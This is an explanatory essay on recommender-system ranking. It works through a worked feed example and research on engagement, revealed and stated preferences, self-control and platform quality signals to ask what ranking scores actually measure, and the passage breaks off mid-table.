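# Stated preferences, platform goals and personal values in recommender systems: what each one measures

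## How recommender systems choose, and what they could be asked to serve

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed, songs on a streaming service, news stories or products in an online shop. Unlike a search engine, it can work without a query. There are far more items than anyone could look through, so their order largely determines what a person sees. The software orders items by a score it computes for each one, called the ranking objective. Engineers mostly base this score on engagement, which is behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time, and sometimes on survey answers. People also hold personal values, which are broad goals such as caring for others or achieving something, and psychologists have long studied these as guides to behaviour. A score based on engagement may have little to do with these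 values.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

Most commercial recommenders follow the same basic steps. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), which has co-authors at Meta, Google and Spotify, describes them. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough procedure then picks a few hundred to a few thousand candidates from what may be billions of items. A slower model scores each candidate for the particular user, and the highest-scoring items make up the feed. Many systems add a last step that compares the items with one another, so that users don't get five posts in a row on the same topic.

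Outsiders know more than usual about how X, formerly Twitter, chooses posts, because the company has published large parts of its code since 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline. When a user opens the "For You" feed, X gathers some 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers, whom it finds through models of the user's interests. Filters drop posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a model predicts the probability of 15 different reactions, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then adjusts the total with further multipliers. With the default settings, a post from a stranger keeps 0.75 of its score, and a stranger's reply to someone else keeps 0.5625,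 because a second factor of 0.75 applies to replies. Finally, X mixes in advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

The middle step fits on one line. If *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of reaction *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight on that reaction, then

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that estimating the probabilities and setting the weights are different kinds of task. Estimating the probabilities is forecasting, and anyone with the logs can check a forecast against what users went on to do. The platform sets the weights by judging how much each reaction is worth. More data about behaviour will improve the forecast, but it cannot by itself determine whether a reply should count for more than a like.

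In 2023 X's ranking algorithm gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited had zeros in place of the real weights. In August 2026 X released much more, including the parameters that weight the signals, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. By then the reply weight had fallen to 5.0, but when Li and Gao put the new weights into their reconstruction of the 2023 algorithm, the order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order).

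Any figure for a ranking weight needs a date because platforms adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about the first release. Weights can also be negative. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick that follows X's code releases, reported in early December 2026 that a predicted "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. A predicted like had a weight of 0.708, so it took nearly 79 expected likes to cancel one expected "not interested".

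### Four posts and one user

Suppose Martin opens his feed and the platform has four candidate posts: a clip attacking a rival party, a friend's post about nursing her father, an explainer on a local housing plan, and a dog video. For each post, the platform predicts whether he will like it, reply to it, and watch or read it to the end. It gives these reactions weights of 1, 10 and 2, respectively.

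| Post | Chance of a like (weight 1) | Chance of a reply (weight 10) | Chance of a full watch (weight 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack clip | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.25 |
| Dog video | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| Friend's post | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| Housing explainer | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

The clip's sum is 0.05 + 1.00 + 1.20 = 2.25, which puts it at the top of the feed even though Martin is less likely to like it than any of the other three. In a sum, more of one reaction can always make up for less of another, and the weights determine how much more is needed. Li and Gao call this property "engagement fungibility". They worry about quick likes and retweets standing in for thoughtful replies, whereas in Martin's feed replies and watch time stand in for missing likes.

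Different weights give different feeds from the same predictions about Martin. If the platform counted only likes, the friend's post would come first and the clip last. If it counted only full watches, the dog would come first and the clip second. Halving the reply weight to 5 leaves the order unchanged but narrows the clip's lead over the dog to 1.75 against 1.70. The dog moves ahead if the reply weight falls below about 4.4.

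The explainer scores lower than the friend's post on all three predictions, and it scores lower than the dog video on two and ties on the third. So no set of positive weights can rank it above third place. Even if it were the post that Martin would be most glad to have seen, the platform couldn't show it to him first just by adjusting the weights. It would have to add something to the score on which the explainer does better.

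### Candidates for the missing ingredient

Engagement is behaviour recorded during normal use of a platform. Stray and colleagues add that it consists of behaviours "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else, so it is a stand-in for value. Most recommenders are built around some form of engagement, though many also use other signals, such as the credibility of a source.

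A revealed preference, an idea from economics, is what an observer infers that a person wants from what that person chose or did. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, write that ranking algorithms typically optimise revealed preferences, which they equate with clicks, shares and likes. It helps to distinguish engagement from revealed preference, because an observer can have an accurate record that Martin watched a clip to the end and still be wrong to infer that he wants more clips like it.

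The platform has its own goals, such as keeping subscribers or selling advertising, which may or may not match what the user wants. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined users. They tended to say that engagement metrics persist because the metrics suit the platform's incentives. This was the participants' impression, and they could not see the companies' reasoning.

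A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, whether about one item or in general. *Compass* (2026), a paper on adjusting social media feeds, makes the same distinction between what users say explicitly and what their clicks and watch time suggest. Martin might finish the attack clip and then mark it as a waste of time. He might also tell the platform, without any particular post in mind, that he would like less party politics.

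An ideal preference is what a person says they would like to want, rather than what they feel drawn to now. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) note in *What are you optimizing for?* that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect. They suggest showing users a summary of their past month on a platform and asking them, after some reflection, how well that time matched their goals. A survey would record both ideal and stated preferences, so the two differ in what the survey asks and how much thought people are asked to give their answers.

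A personal value, such as caring or achievement, is a broad goal that a person holds across situations and uses to judge options. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has arranged 19 such values in a widely used scheme. Values are more general than preferences, so knowing that Martin prizes caring isn't enough to rank his four posts. A person or a model must also rate how strongly each post expresses caring.

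Writers on recommenders often use "values" more loosely. Stray and colleagues (2022) adopt a definition from the design literature, "what a person or group of people consider important in life", and their list of values includes privacy, transparency and accountability. These are mostly things people ask of a platform or a society. A platform could do well on all of them without having any information about whether Martin cares more about tradition or novelty.

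### Measuring something nobody can observe

A value is a construct, meaning something that a measure aims to capture but that can't be observed directly. A preference is also a construct if it is more than the choice itself. Any measure of a construct therefore relies on assumptions about how what we observe, such as a click or a ticked box, relates to the construct. Researchers judge such measures mainly on two properties.

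Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Researchers check whether a person scores similarly on two occasions, whether two judges agree about the same post, and whether differently worded questions produce matching answers. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. A measure can be highly reliable and still have little validity. Counting Martin's full watches in the log twice gives the same number, but he may have been angry while he watched the clip, or left the phone running on the table.

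Platforms have used reading time as a sign of satisfaction, but it can be misleading. Stray and colleagues report that it can vary a lot depending on whether an article was the first one a person clicked in a list. They also give the example of older users who read more slowly than younger ones. Reading time would overstate these older users' satisfaction, so a platform that took it at face value would conclude that it was serving them well even if it wasn't.

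The 2022 paper lists four parts of validity that matter for computational systems. A measure should look plausible on its face, cover all the relevant parts of the concept, agree with other accepted measures of the same thing, and differ from measures of other things. The last test is easy to overlook. If a score for how well a feed serves a user's concern for others rose and fell with likes, there would be little reason to think it measured anything new.

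A measure can also lose validity once people know that something depends on it, as when teachers start teaching to the test. This is known as Goodhart's law. On feeds, people write posts specifically to attract replies because posts that get replies are shown to more people. X's recent code includes a label for such posts, and X says that a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule is in force. Still, the label suggests that X's engineers no longer take every predicted reply as a sign of a good post.

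Platforms rely on behavioural data largely because they have many orders of magnitude more of it than of survey answers or paid human labels. Surveys let researchers ask exactly what they want to know, but they reach only a tiny fraction of users, and paid labelling is expensive. Some companies train a model on the survey answers they have to predict how every other user would respond. These predictions are only estimates, so companies have to keep checking them against real answers.

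### How recommenders became an alignment problem

Research on AI alignment studies how to make an AI system act on the values of its principal, the person it acts for. In 2021 Stray and colleagues applied this question to feeds. What they call the "recommender alignment problem" is how to make a recommender serve its users' goals as well as those of its designers and of the wider society. The change from one principal to several matters because these parties may want different things from the same posts.

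Clickbait was among the first failures recognised as misalignment. Early systems often ranked items by how likely users were to click on them, which rewarded attention-grabbing headlines more than the content of the articles. Engineers responded with measures harder to game, such as reading time, and later with classifiers trained on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. The 2021 paper finds that many other fixes follow the same process, in which designers identify a problem, collect labelled examples, train a model on them and adjust the ranking.

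The routine has worked, but Stray and colleagues object that it is reactive. Each round can take months or years, designers address only the problems they happen to see, and fixing one problem may cause another. For example, optimising for time spent in the app instead of clicks might reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They would prefer systems that learn values from the people affected. The larger group behind the 2022 synthesis, 21 authors from universities, companies and civil society, observed that telling a platform not to optimise engagement leaves it without an objective. Their list of open problems includes better measurement of values and feedback that does not come from behaviour.

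*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence to date on whether any measure now in use tracks the values that users hold. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and then examined their feeds. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts in line with them, according to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford HAI's account of the study.

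The other question is whether ranking by values would serve people better. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) shows that such ranking is at least feasible. Its experiments reordered people's own feeds according to Schwartz's values, and participants could tell the result from an engagement ranking. Being able to tell two feeds apart doesn't mean that people are better off with one of them. Even if a platform measured Martin's values without error, it might still give him a feed that merely echoes his tastes. Epstein raises this risk about the browser extension his team built to rerank feeds by users' own stated values.

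## Engagement as evidence of what a person wants

The platform put the attack clip at the top of Martin's feed because it expected him to reply to the clip and watch it to the end. Anyone who defends that order has to explain why his behaviour is good evidence of what he wants. The usual explanation is the revealed-preference argument, which has three premises:

1. Users choose freely among the options in front of them.
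2. Their choices follow their preferences.
3. Serving users means satisfying their preferences.

Together, these claims imply that a platform serves people by giving them more of what they choose. Replies and full watches are choices, so ranking by expected engagement would serve Martin, whatever he said about the clip afterwards.

### Why trust behaviour

Martin chooses to open the app when he could spend the time in many other ways. If he comes back every evening for years, the simplest explanation is that he gets something out of it. People can also say they want something without acting on it. A subscriber may tell a streaming service that she wants documentaries and then spend her evenings on crime dramas. If the service followed her stated preference and she cancelled, it would be hard to argue that it had served her better. Surveys have biases of their own, because people like to give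 answers that reflect well on them and those who respond may differ from those who don't.

The commentary *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) calls the commitment to revealed preferences "outmoded and indefensible". But Morewedge and colleagues also point out that people often can't explain their preferences. For example, someone can know that the nachos look better without knowing how he reached that judgement. So they do not want to replace behavioural data with survey answers altogether.

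Defenders of engagement data don't have to claim that every click is a considered choice. People tap the wrong thing or leave videos running, but if such errors are random, they will largely cancel out over thousands of clicks. Errors that all point the same way are a harder problem because they don't cancel out. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of retirement saving. Suppose people save more when the money comes out of future raises than when it comes out of present pay. An algorithm trained on the first arrangement would infer that people prefer to save a lot, and one trained on the second would infer that they prefer to save little. More data of the same kind would make each estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

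### Two weeks of reading about an illness

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) imagines a reader whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks she reads everything she can about it, watches explainer videos and opens headlines that promise new treatments. Then the results are reassuring, and both of them move on. Her feed may keep showing her content about the illness, because for two weeks she behaved like someone who wanted to know about it.

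She did want to know about it, so the first two premises hold. The mistake is inferring what she wants now from what she wanted then. A platform can reduce this error by giving more weight to recent behaviour. But that takes time to work, and if she opens one of the leftover articles out of curiosity, the platform gets new evidence of an interest she no longer has.

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, says people finish a video because they enjoy it, are frightened by it or are checking whether it is true. Watch time alone can't reliably separate these reasons, which call for different recommendations. Someone who enjoyed the video might like another, while someone who was checking it needs a better source.

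The example also shows how preferences differ from values. The reader's interest in the illness lasted two weeks, but the concern for her friend that prompted it had probably lasted for years. Someone worried about her own health, or a medical student before an exam, could have left the same clicks. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes the same ambiguity in a person who installs solar panels, whose motive may be sustainability, saving money, both or neither.

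Liscio and colleagues used a Dutch survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies and could write down their reasons. Sometimes the points suggested one value and the reasons another. When the researchers took these conflicts into account and gave priority to the reasons, their estimates of people's values came closer to human evaluators' estimates. Click logs, like the points, record people's choices but not their reasons.

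### The same clicks, opposite explanations

A platform can't work out people's reasons from their behaviour alone, however much data it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A person can be modeled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to work backwards to the reward function and planner that produced them.

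Suppose Martin always opens the attack clip when the feed shows it next to the housing explainer. At least four pairs are consistent with this behavior.

| Explanation | Worth of the clip | Worth of the explainer | How Martin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes the clip and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the best |
| He dislikes the clip and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst |
| He doesn't care either way | 0 | 0 | Opens the clip regardless |
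| He would rather have the explainer but reacts to provocation | 0 | 1 | Takes whatever angers him most |

All four explanations predict the same clicks. If the first is true, the platform should show Martin more attack clips. If the second or fourth is true, it should show him the explainer. Watching him for longer won't show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and even then, for any set of wants, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour. An observer who acts on a guess about those wants can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

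Scientists who face many explanations for the same facts usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanations in the first three rows are very simple by this measure, because a short program can construct each of them from the behaviour itself. An explanation and its opposite are also about equally simple, since reversing both the wants and the way of choosing takes only a few extra symbols. The explanation in the fourth row, which a friend of Martin's might find the most believable, needs a longer program because it has to specify what angers him and how strongly anger affects his behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation would therefore mean choosing one that nobody who knew Martin would accept.

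The last step is an argument rather than a proof, because no one has formally defined what makes an explanation believable. The result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

Nobody seriously thinks that Martin always picks what he likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and they say people know this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that observing choices can't supply them. One such assumption is the second premise of the revealed-preference argument, that people take the best option. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is often an acceptable approximation, though someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Their result means that Martin's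 engagement data can't be the evidence for the premise, though it may still be true of him.

### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) replaces the second premise and works out what would follow. It compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or he may be hoping that the host will move the bowl.

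Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive part and a reflective part. The reflective part decides whether to open the app. While it remains interested, each post is worth *v* to it on average, and it could have spent the same time on something worth *W*. After each post, it is still interested with probability *q*. But each post also has a probability *p* of grabbing the impulsive part, and then the user moves on to the next post without deciding anything. The user can leave only after a post that doesn't grab the impulsive part. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, after food that makes people want another bite.

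A session therefore has two stretches. In the first, the user is interested and gains *v* − *W* per post. In the second, he has had enough but keeps scrolling, and he loses *W* per post. On average,

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective part doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose a post is worth 1.5 to Martin, the alternative is worth 1, and *q* is 0.9, so he stays interested for ten posts on average. The first three rows below differ only in how moreish the posts are. In the last row, the posts aren't moreish but hold his interest for longer.

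| Posts on offer | *p* | *q* | Session length | Benefit to Martin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never grab him | 0 | 0.90 | 10 posts | 5 |
| Grab him half the time | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 posts | 4 |
| Grab him four times in five | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 posts | 1 |
| Never grab him, interest lasts longer | 0 | about 0.93 | 14 posts | 7 |

A platform would record 14 posts in each of the last two rows, though Martin benefits seven times as much in one as in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims only to make its users better off, rather than to earn a profit. Even that platform makes mistakes if it treats longer sessions as a sign of greater benefit.

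If the platform keeps making its posts more moreish, sessions grow to 15 posts. At that point, *p* is 5/6 and Martin's benefit is zero. If the posts become any more moreish, he stops opening the app. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then a devoted user quit "cold turkey". This also weakens the argument from people's return visits. In the model, a visit does show that Martin expects to benefit, but his benefit falls to zero at the session length that looks best to the platform.

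Posts can be both more moreish and better. Suppose that more moreish posts are also more enjoyable, so that each is worth an extra 0.4 × *p*. Martin's benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, falls to 4.2 at 0.8 and reaches zero just below 0.9, while his sessions keep getting longer. Engagement is therefore a good guide to his benefit until *p* reaches about 0.5, and a bad one after that. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is close to ideal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, so the revealed-preference argument may be nearly right for some platforms.

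Session length alone doesn't show whether people value what they watch or just find it hard to stop. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, that may be a sign that people are finding it hard to stop. Autoplay can offer another clue. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. The weights on likes and replies don't by themselves show whether users reacted on impulse or after reflection.

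The model also depends on a normative assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues state openly, that only the reflective part's preferences count as the user's actual preferences. The numbers in the table can't justify this assumption, and someone could object that an evening of dog videos is as much Martin's own choice as his plan to read about housing.

If people do have these two sides, there is reason to expect recommenders to learn more about the impulsive one. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. Her paper offers a framework and no new data. Morewedge and colleagues cite a Facebook audit consistent with her argument. An algorithm trained on what people consumed in their news feeds showed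 more bias against people outside their group than one trained on whom they had added as friends, a choice people tend to think about for longer.

A user who understands this can try to steer the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music when she opens a music app at work. The app plays one track after another until she stops it, and the platform earns more the longer she listens. Suppose lively music keeps her listening for ten tracks and calm music for five. If she accepts whatever the app offers, the platform earns more by offering lively music. To make calm music more profitable, she has to turn down lively music more than half the time, including when she would have enjoyed it. Some refusals in the log are then tactical, and an observer who read them as dislikes would again be wrong.

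### How much use people would rather avoid

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical user. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much real phone use comes from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads, and the participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so the figures below include some use unrelated to feeds.

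One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it on the spot. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. People with no self-control problems would have little reason to pay for limits on their own phone use.

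The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, since using them less for a while left people wanting them less. Habit also means that 22 minutes understates the problem, because each lapse today makes another more likely tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that without self-control problems people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day.

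Individuals differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If a platform discounted everyone's watch time by a third, the discount would be much too large for the first group and much too small for the second.

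A defender of revealed preference can fairly argue that setting a limit is also a choice, so the experiment did measure preferences through behaviour. But an ordinary feed never records that behaviour. Martin might set a limit on Monday and scroll up to it on Tuesday. These choices conflict, and the ranking algorithm uses only the scrolling.

People can overuse apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users. But people who took the payments reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness and life satisfaction were not significant.

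The 31% figure comes from volunteers who were not representative of American adults, and it rises when the researchers reweight the sample to match the population. It also predates much of the growth of short video. On the other hand, the surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect the tool would have had less effect without that guidance.

The experiment measured minutes, so it can't show which values led people to cut their use. Of two people who each cut half an hour, one may have wanted to get ahead at work and the other to see more of her children. The data also can't show which posts were worth the time people still spent.

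### Using a platform one wishes away

A person with perfect self-control can still be stuck using a product he wishes didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that tested whether TikTok and Instagram are such products.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated risked missing a payment she would have accepted. The second question was the same, except that the researchers would also ask all the other participants at the university to deactivate. The third asked about an arrangement in which every participating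 student, including the respondent, would leave. Students could say that they would need payment for this, or that they would pay to make it happen.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the averages for current users.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves and others stay | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user leaves and others are asked to leave too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
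| All participants on campus leave, the user included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the third case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. This is consistent with the first row. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is at −24 with TikTok there, and leaving alone would lower that by 55, to −79. So he stays, and he is right to, because he can't remove TikTok from the campus by himself.

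This user's choice follows his preferences exactly, so the second premise holds. The problem is with the first premise, because although he chooses freely among the options he has, the one he likes best isn't among them. Engagement data would correctly show that he prefers using TikTok to being the only one without it, but a platform would be wrong to take this as proof that TikTok makes him better off.

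To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or phones, the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, and people still valued those when everyone would lose them. The results could also depend on whether the students believed in the mass deactivation, which was to go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. In the working paper of the same title (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), respondents put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform.

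The dollar figures make the TikTok result look more certain than it is. When asked directly, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, but only 33% of TikTok users did. That question differs from one about going four weeks without TikTok on one campus, though the gap is large. Older users may also feel less pressure to join in than students do.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of them on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. That fear could come from affection for friends, a wish for status or a need for practical news about campus, and the dollar value a user places on a platform doesn't distinguish between these motives. That value also covers the whole platform, so it doesn't indicate how to order the posts within it.

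### Low-quality news on seven platforms

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, found that poor material was also popular where no ranking algorithm was at work, though critics often blame such algorithms for its popularity. They collected nearly 11 million posts linking to news sites, most of them from January 2024, on X, BlueSky, TruthSocial, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They measured quality using combined ratings of 11,520 sites by fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

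The study compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user, because people who share unreliable news might simply have more followers or write catchier posts. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than the same user's links to better ones. Overall, links to the lowest-rated sites got roughly 7% more engagement than links to the highest-rated. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order.

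Mosleh and colleagues suggest that the reason may be user preference, for example for novel, negative or moralising content. That would give defenders of revealed preference some support, since it would suggest that algorithms didn't create the demand. But calling it a preference assumes the second premise. A like takes a moment, and a reshare is partly a message to other people. Neither shows that the person would choose to see more such news, or that she thought it better than the rest. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter provides more direct evidence on this, because it asked users about posts in their own feeds.

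The finding is also easy to overstate, because high-quality news was much more common and received far more engagement in total. The difference comes more from weak engagement with well-known newspapers, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually strong engagement with the worst sites. People may have cared less about those newspapers' stories or already read them elsewhere. The ratings apply to whole sites, not single articles, and the study does not cover Facebook, Instagram or TikTok.

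The researchers also did not measure anyone's values. A person who prizes honesty might reshare a dubious story because she believes it, and another might reshare it because it embarrasses the other side, but each adds one to the count of reshares.

### Preferences that the feed helps to form

The third premise is that serving people means satisfying their preferences, but it does not specify which preferences matter. The reader with the sick friend opened headlines that promised new treatments. Each click satisfied her wish to see the article, but it satisfied her wish for good information about treatments only if the article contained what the headline promised. The log records the same click whether or not it did.

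The feed may also have helped to produce the preference it satisfies. Lerman describes a loop in which the algorithm learns from people's behaviour, and what it then shows them influences what they do next. Small early differences can grow large as the loop repeats. Her example is the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs took most of the attention, but the most popular songs varied widely between groups that had started from identical conditions. The researchers used a separate control group to measure each song's quality and found that it was a poor predictor of popularity. A platform that could observe only one of the ranked groups would have mistaken the most popular songs for the ones people liked best.

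## The goals platforms set, and the harms they are tested for

Managers who accepted all these objections might still rank posts by engagement, because engagement can serve the company even where it is poor evidence of what users want. The company mostly wants to keep people coming back and to earn money from their visits. But engineers can't work out from a revenue target which of four posts to show Martin first, so they rank by things they can predict for each post and hope that the resulting rankings serve the company's goals overall.

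### From company targets to ranking weights

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. The review describes practice up to early 2024, and part of it is based on reports from participants who did not name their employers. It distinguishes four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something.

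| Level | What the company uses it for | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Setting targets for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue |
| Long comparison | Judging a team's work over 6 to 12 months against users who never received it | Change in daily users or in posts seen |
| Launch test | Deciding whether to release one change, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, posts seen or quality |
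| Ranking score | Ordering posts for each user | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

Someone who says a platform "maximises engagement" could mean any of these. Martin's scores, such as the clip's 2.25, belong in the bottom row.

The two middle rows rely on A/B tests, in which the company splits users at random, changes the ranking for one group and compares the groups. To set the weight on replies, a platform would ideally try many values and see which one kept the most people using it over a year. Cunningham and colleagues explain that companies can test only a few combinations of weights this way, because each trial has to be large and long. Estimates from ordinary logs are more precise but biased, because people who reply a lot differ from other people in ways the logs don't record. The workshop found no agreed method.

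Participants did share the rule of thumb that reactions which take effort or show intent better predict whether people return. A long comment counts for more than a short one, and a bookmark or a new follow counts for more than a passing click. This could justify giving Martin's replies ten times the weight of his likes. But that weight would reflect how much a reply raises the chance that he comes back, so it would be the same whether he usually replied out of interest or anger.

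Engagement ranking seems to bring people back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. These tests compare a chronological feed with the whole ranking system, which often has hundreds of terms besides predicted engagement, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement alone. Retention also doesn't necessarily mean satisfaction, since the students who stayed on TikTok while wishing it didn't exist would count as retained.

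### Short tests, long tests and quality scores

Platforms also score posts for quality, including spam, nudity and informativeness. Some scores come from paid raters, some from models trained on the raters' labels, and some from simple rules. The quality rating is a separately weighted term in the ranking score. It can work against engagement, since many workshop participants had found that lower-quality posts drew more engagement, especially on politics and health.

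YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse, removing many of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. If the companies had relied on two-week launch tests, YouTube would probably have rejected its change and Facebook would probably have dropped its quality terms. Both decisions would have been mistakes by the companies' own longer-run measures.

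Besides retention, Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press as reasons for platforms to use quality terms. A demotion that satisfies advertisers may not suit the people who no longer see the post. A quality score is also the same for every viewer, so a higher weight on informativeness would raise the housing explainer's ranking both for Martin and for someone with no interest in housing.

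Some platforms change the weights for one kind of content. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. If Martin's platform dropped the reply term for political posts, the attack clip's score would fall from 2.25 to 1.25, moving it from first place to third, behind the dog video (1.75) and the friend's post (1.30). The housing explainer, if it also counted as political, would drop from 0.48 to 0.38 and stay last.

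### Predicted survey answers

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop surveyed users about individual posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth their time. They surveyed only a small random sample of users, so the ranking score uses a model's prediction of how each user would answer.

Predictions of this kind can be weak. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, although it could do better in some cases. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers. If a model this weak is well calibrated, its predictions will stay close to the average. For example, if half of all answers are "yes", most of its predicted probabilities of a "yes" will fall between about 0.4 and 0.6.

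Suppose the platform predicts the probability that Martin will rate each item "worth my time" and adds it to the item's score. The probabilities are 0.40 for the clip, 0.45 for the dog, 0.55 for his friend's post and 0.60 for the explainer.

| Post | No survey term | Survey weight 12 | Survey weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack clip | 2.25 | 7.05 | 10.25 |
| Dog video | 1.75 | 7.15 | 10.75 |
| Friend's post | 1.30 | 7.90 | 12.30 |
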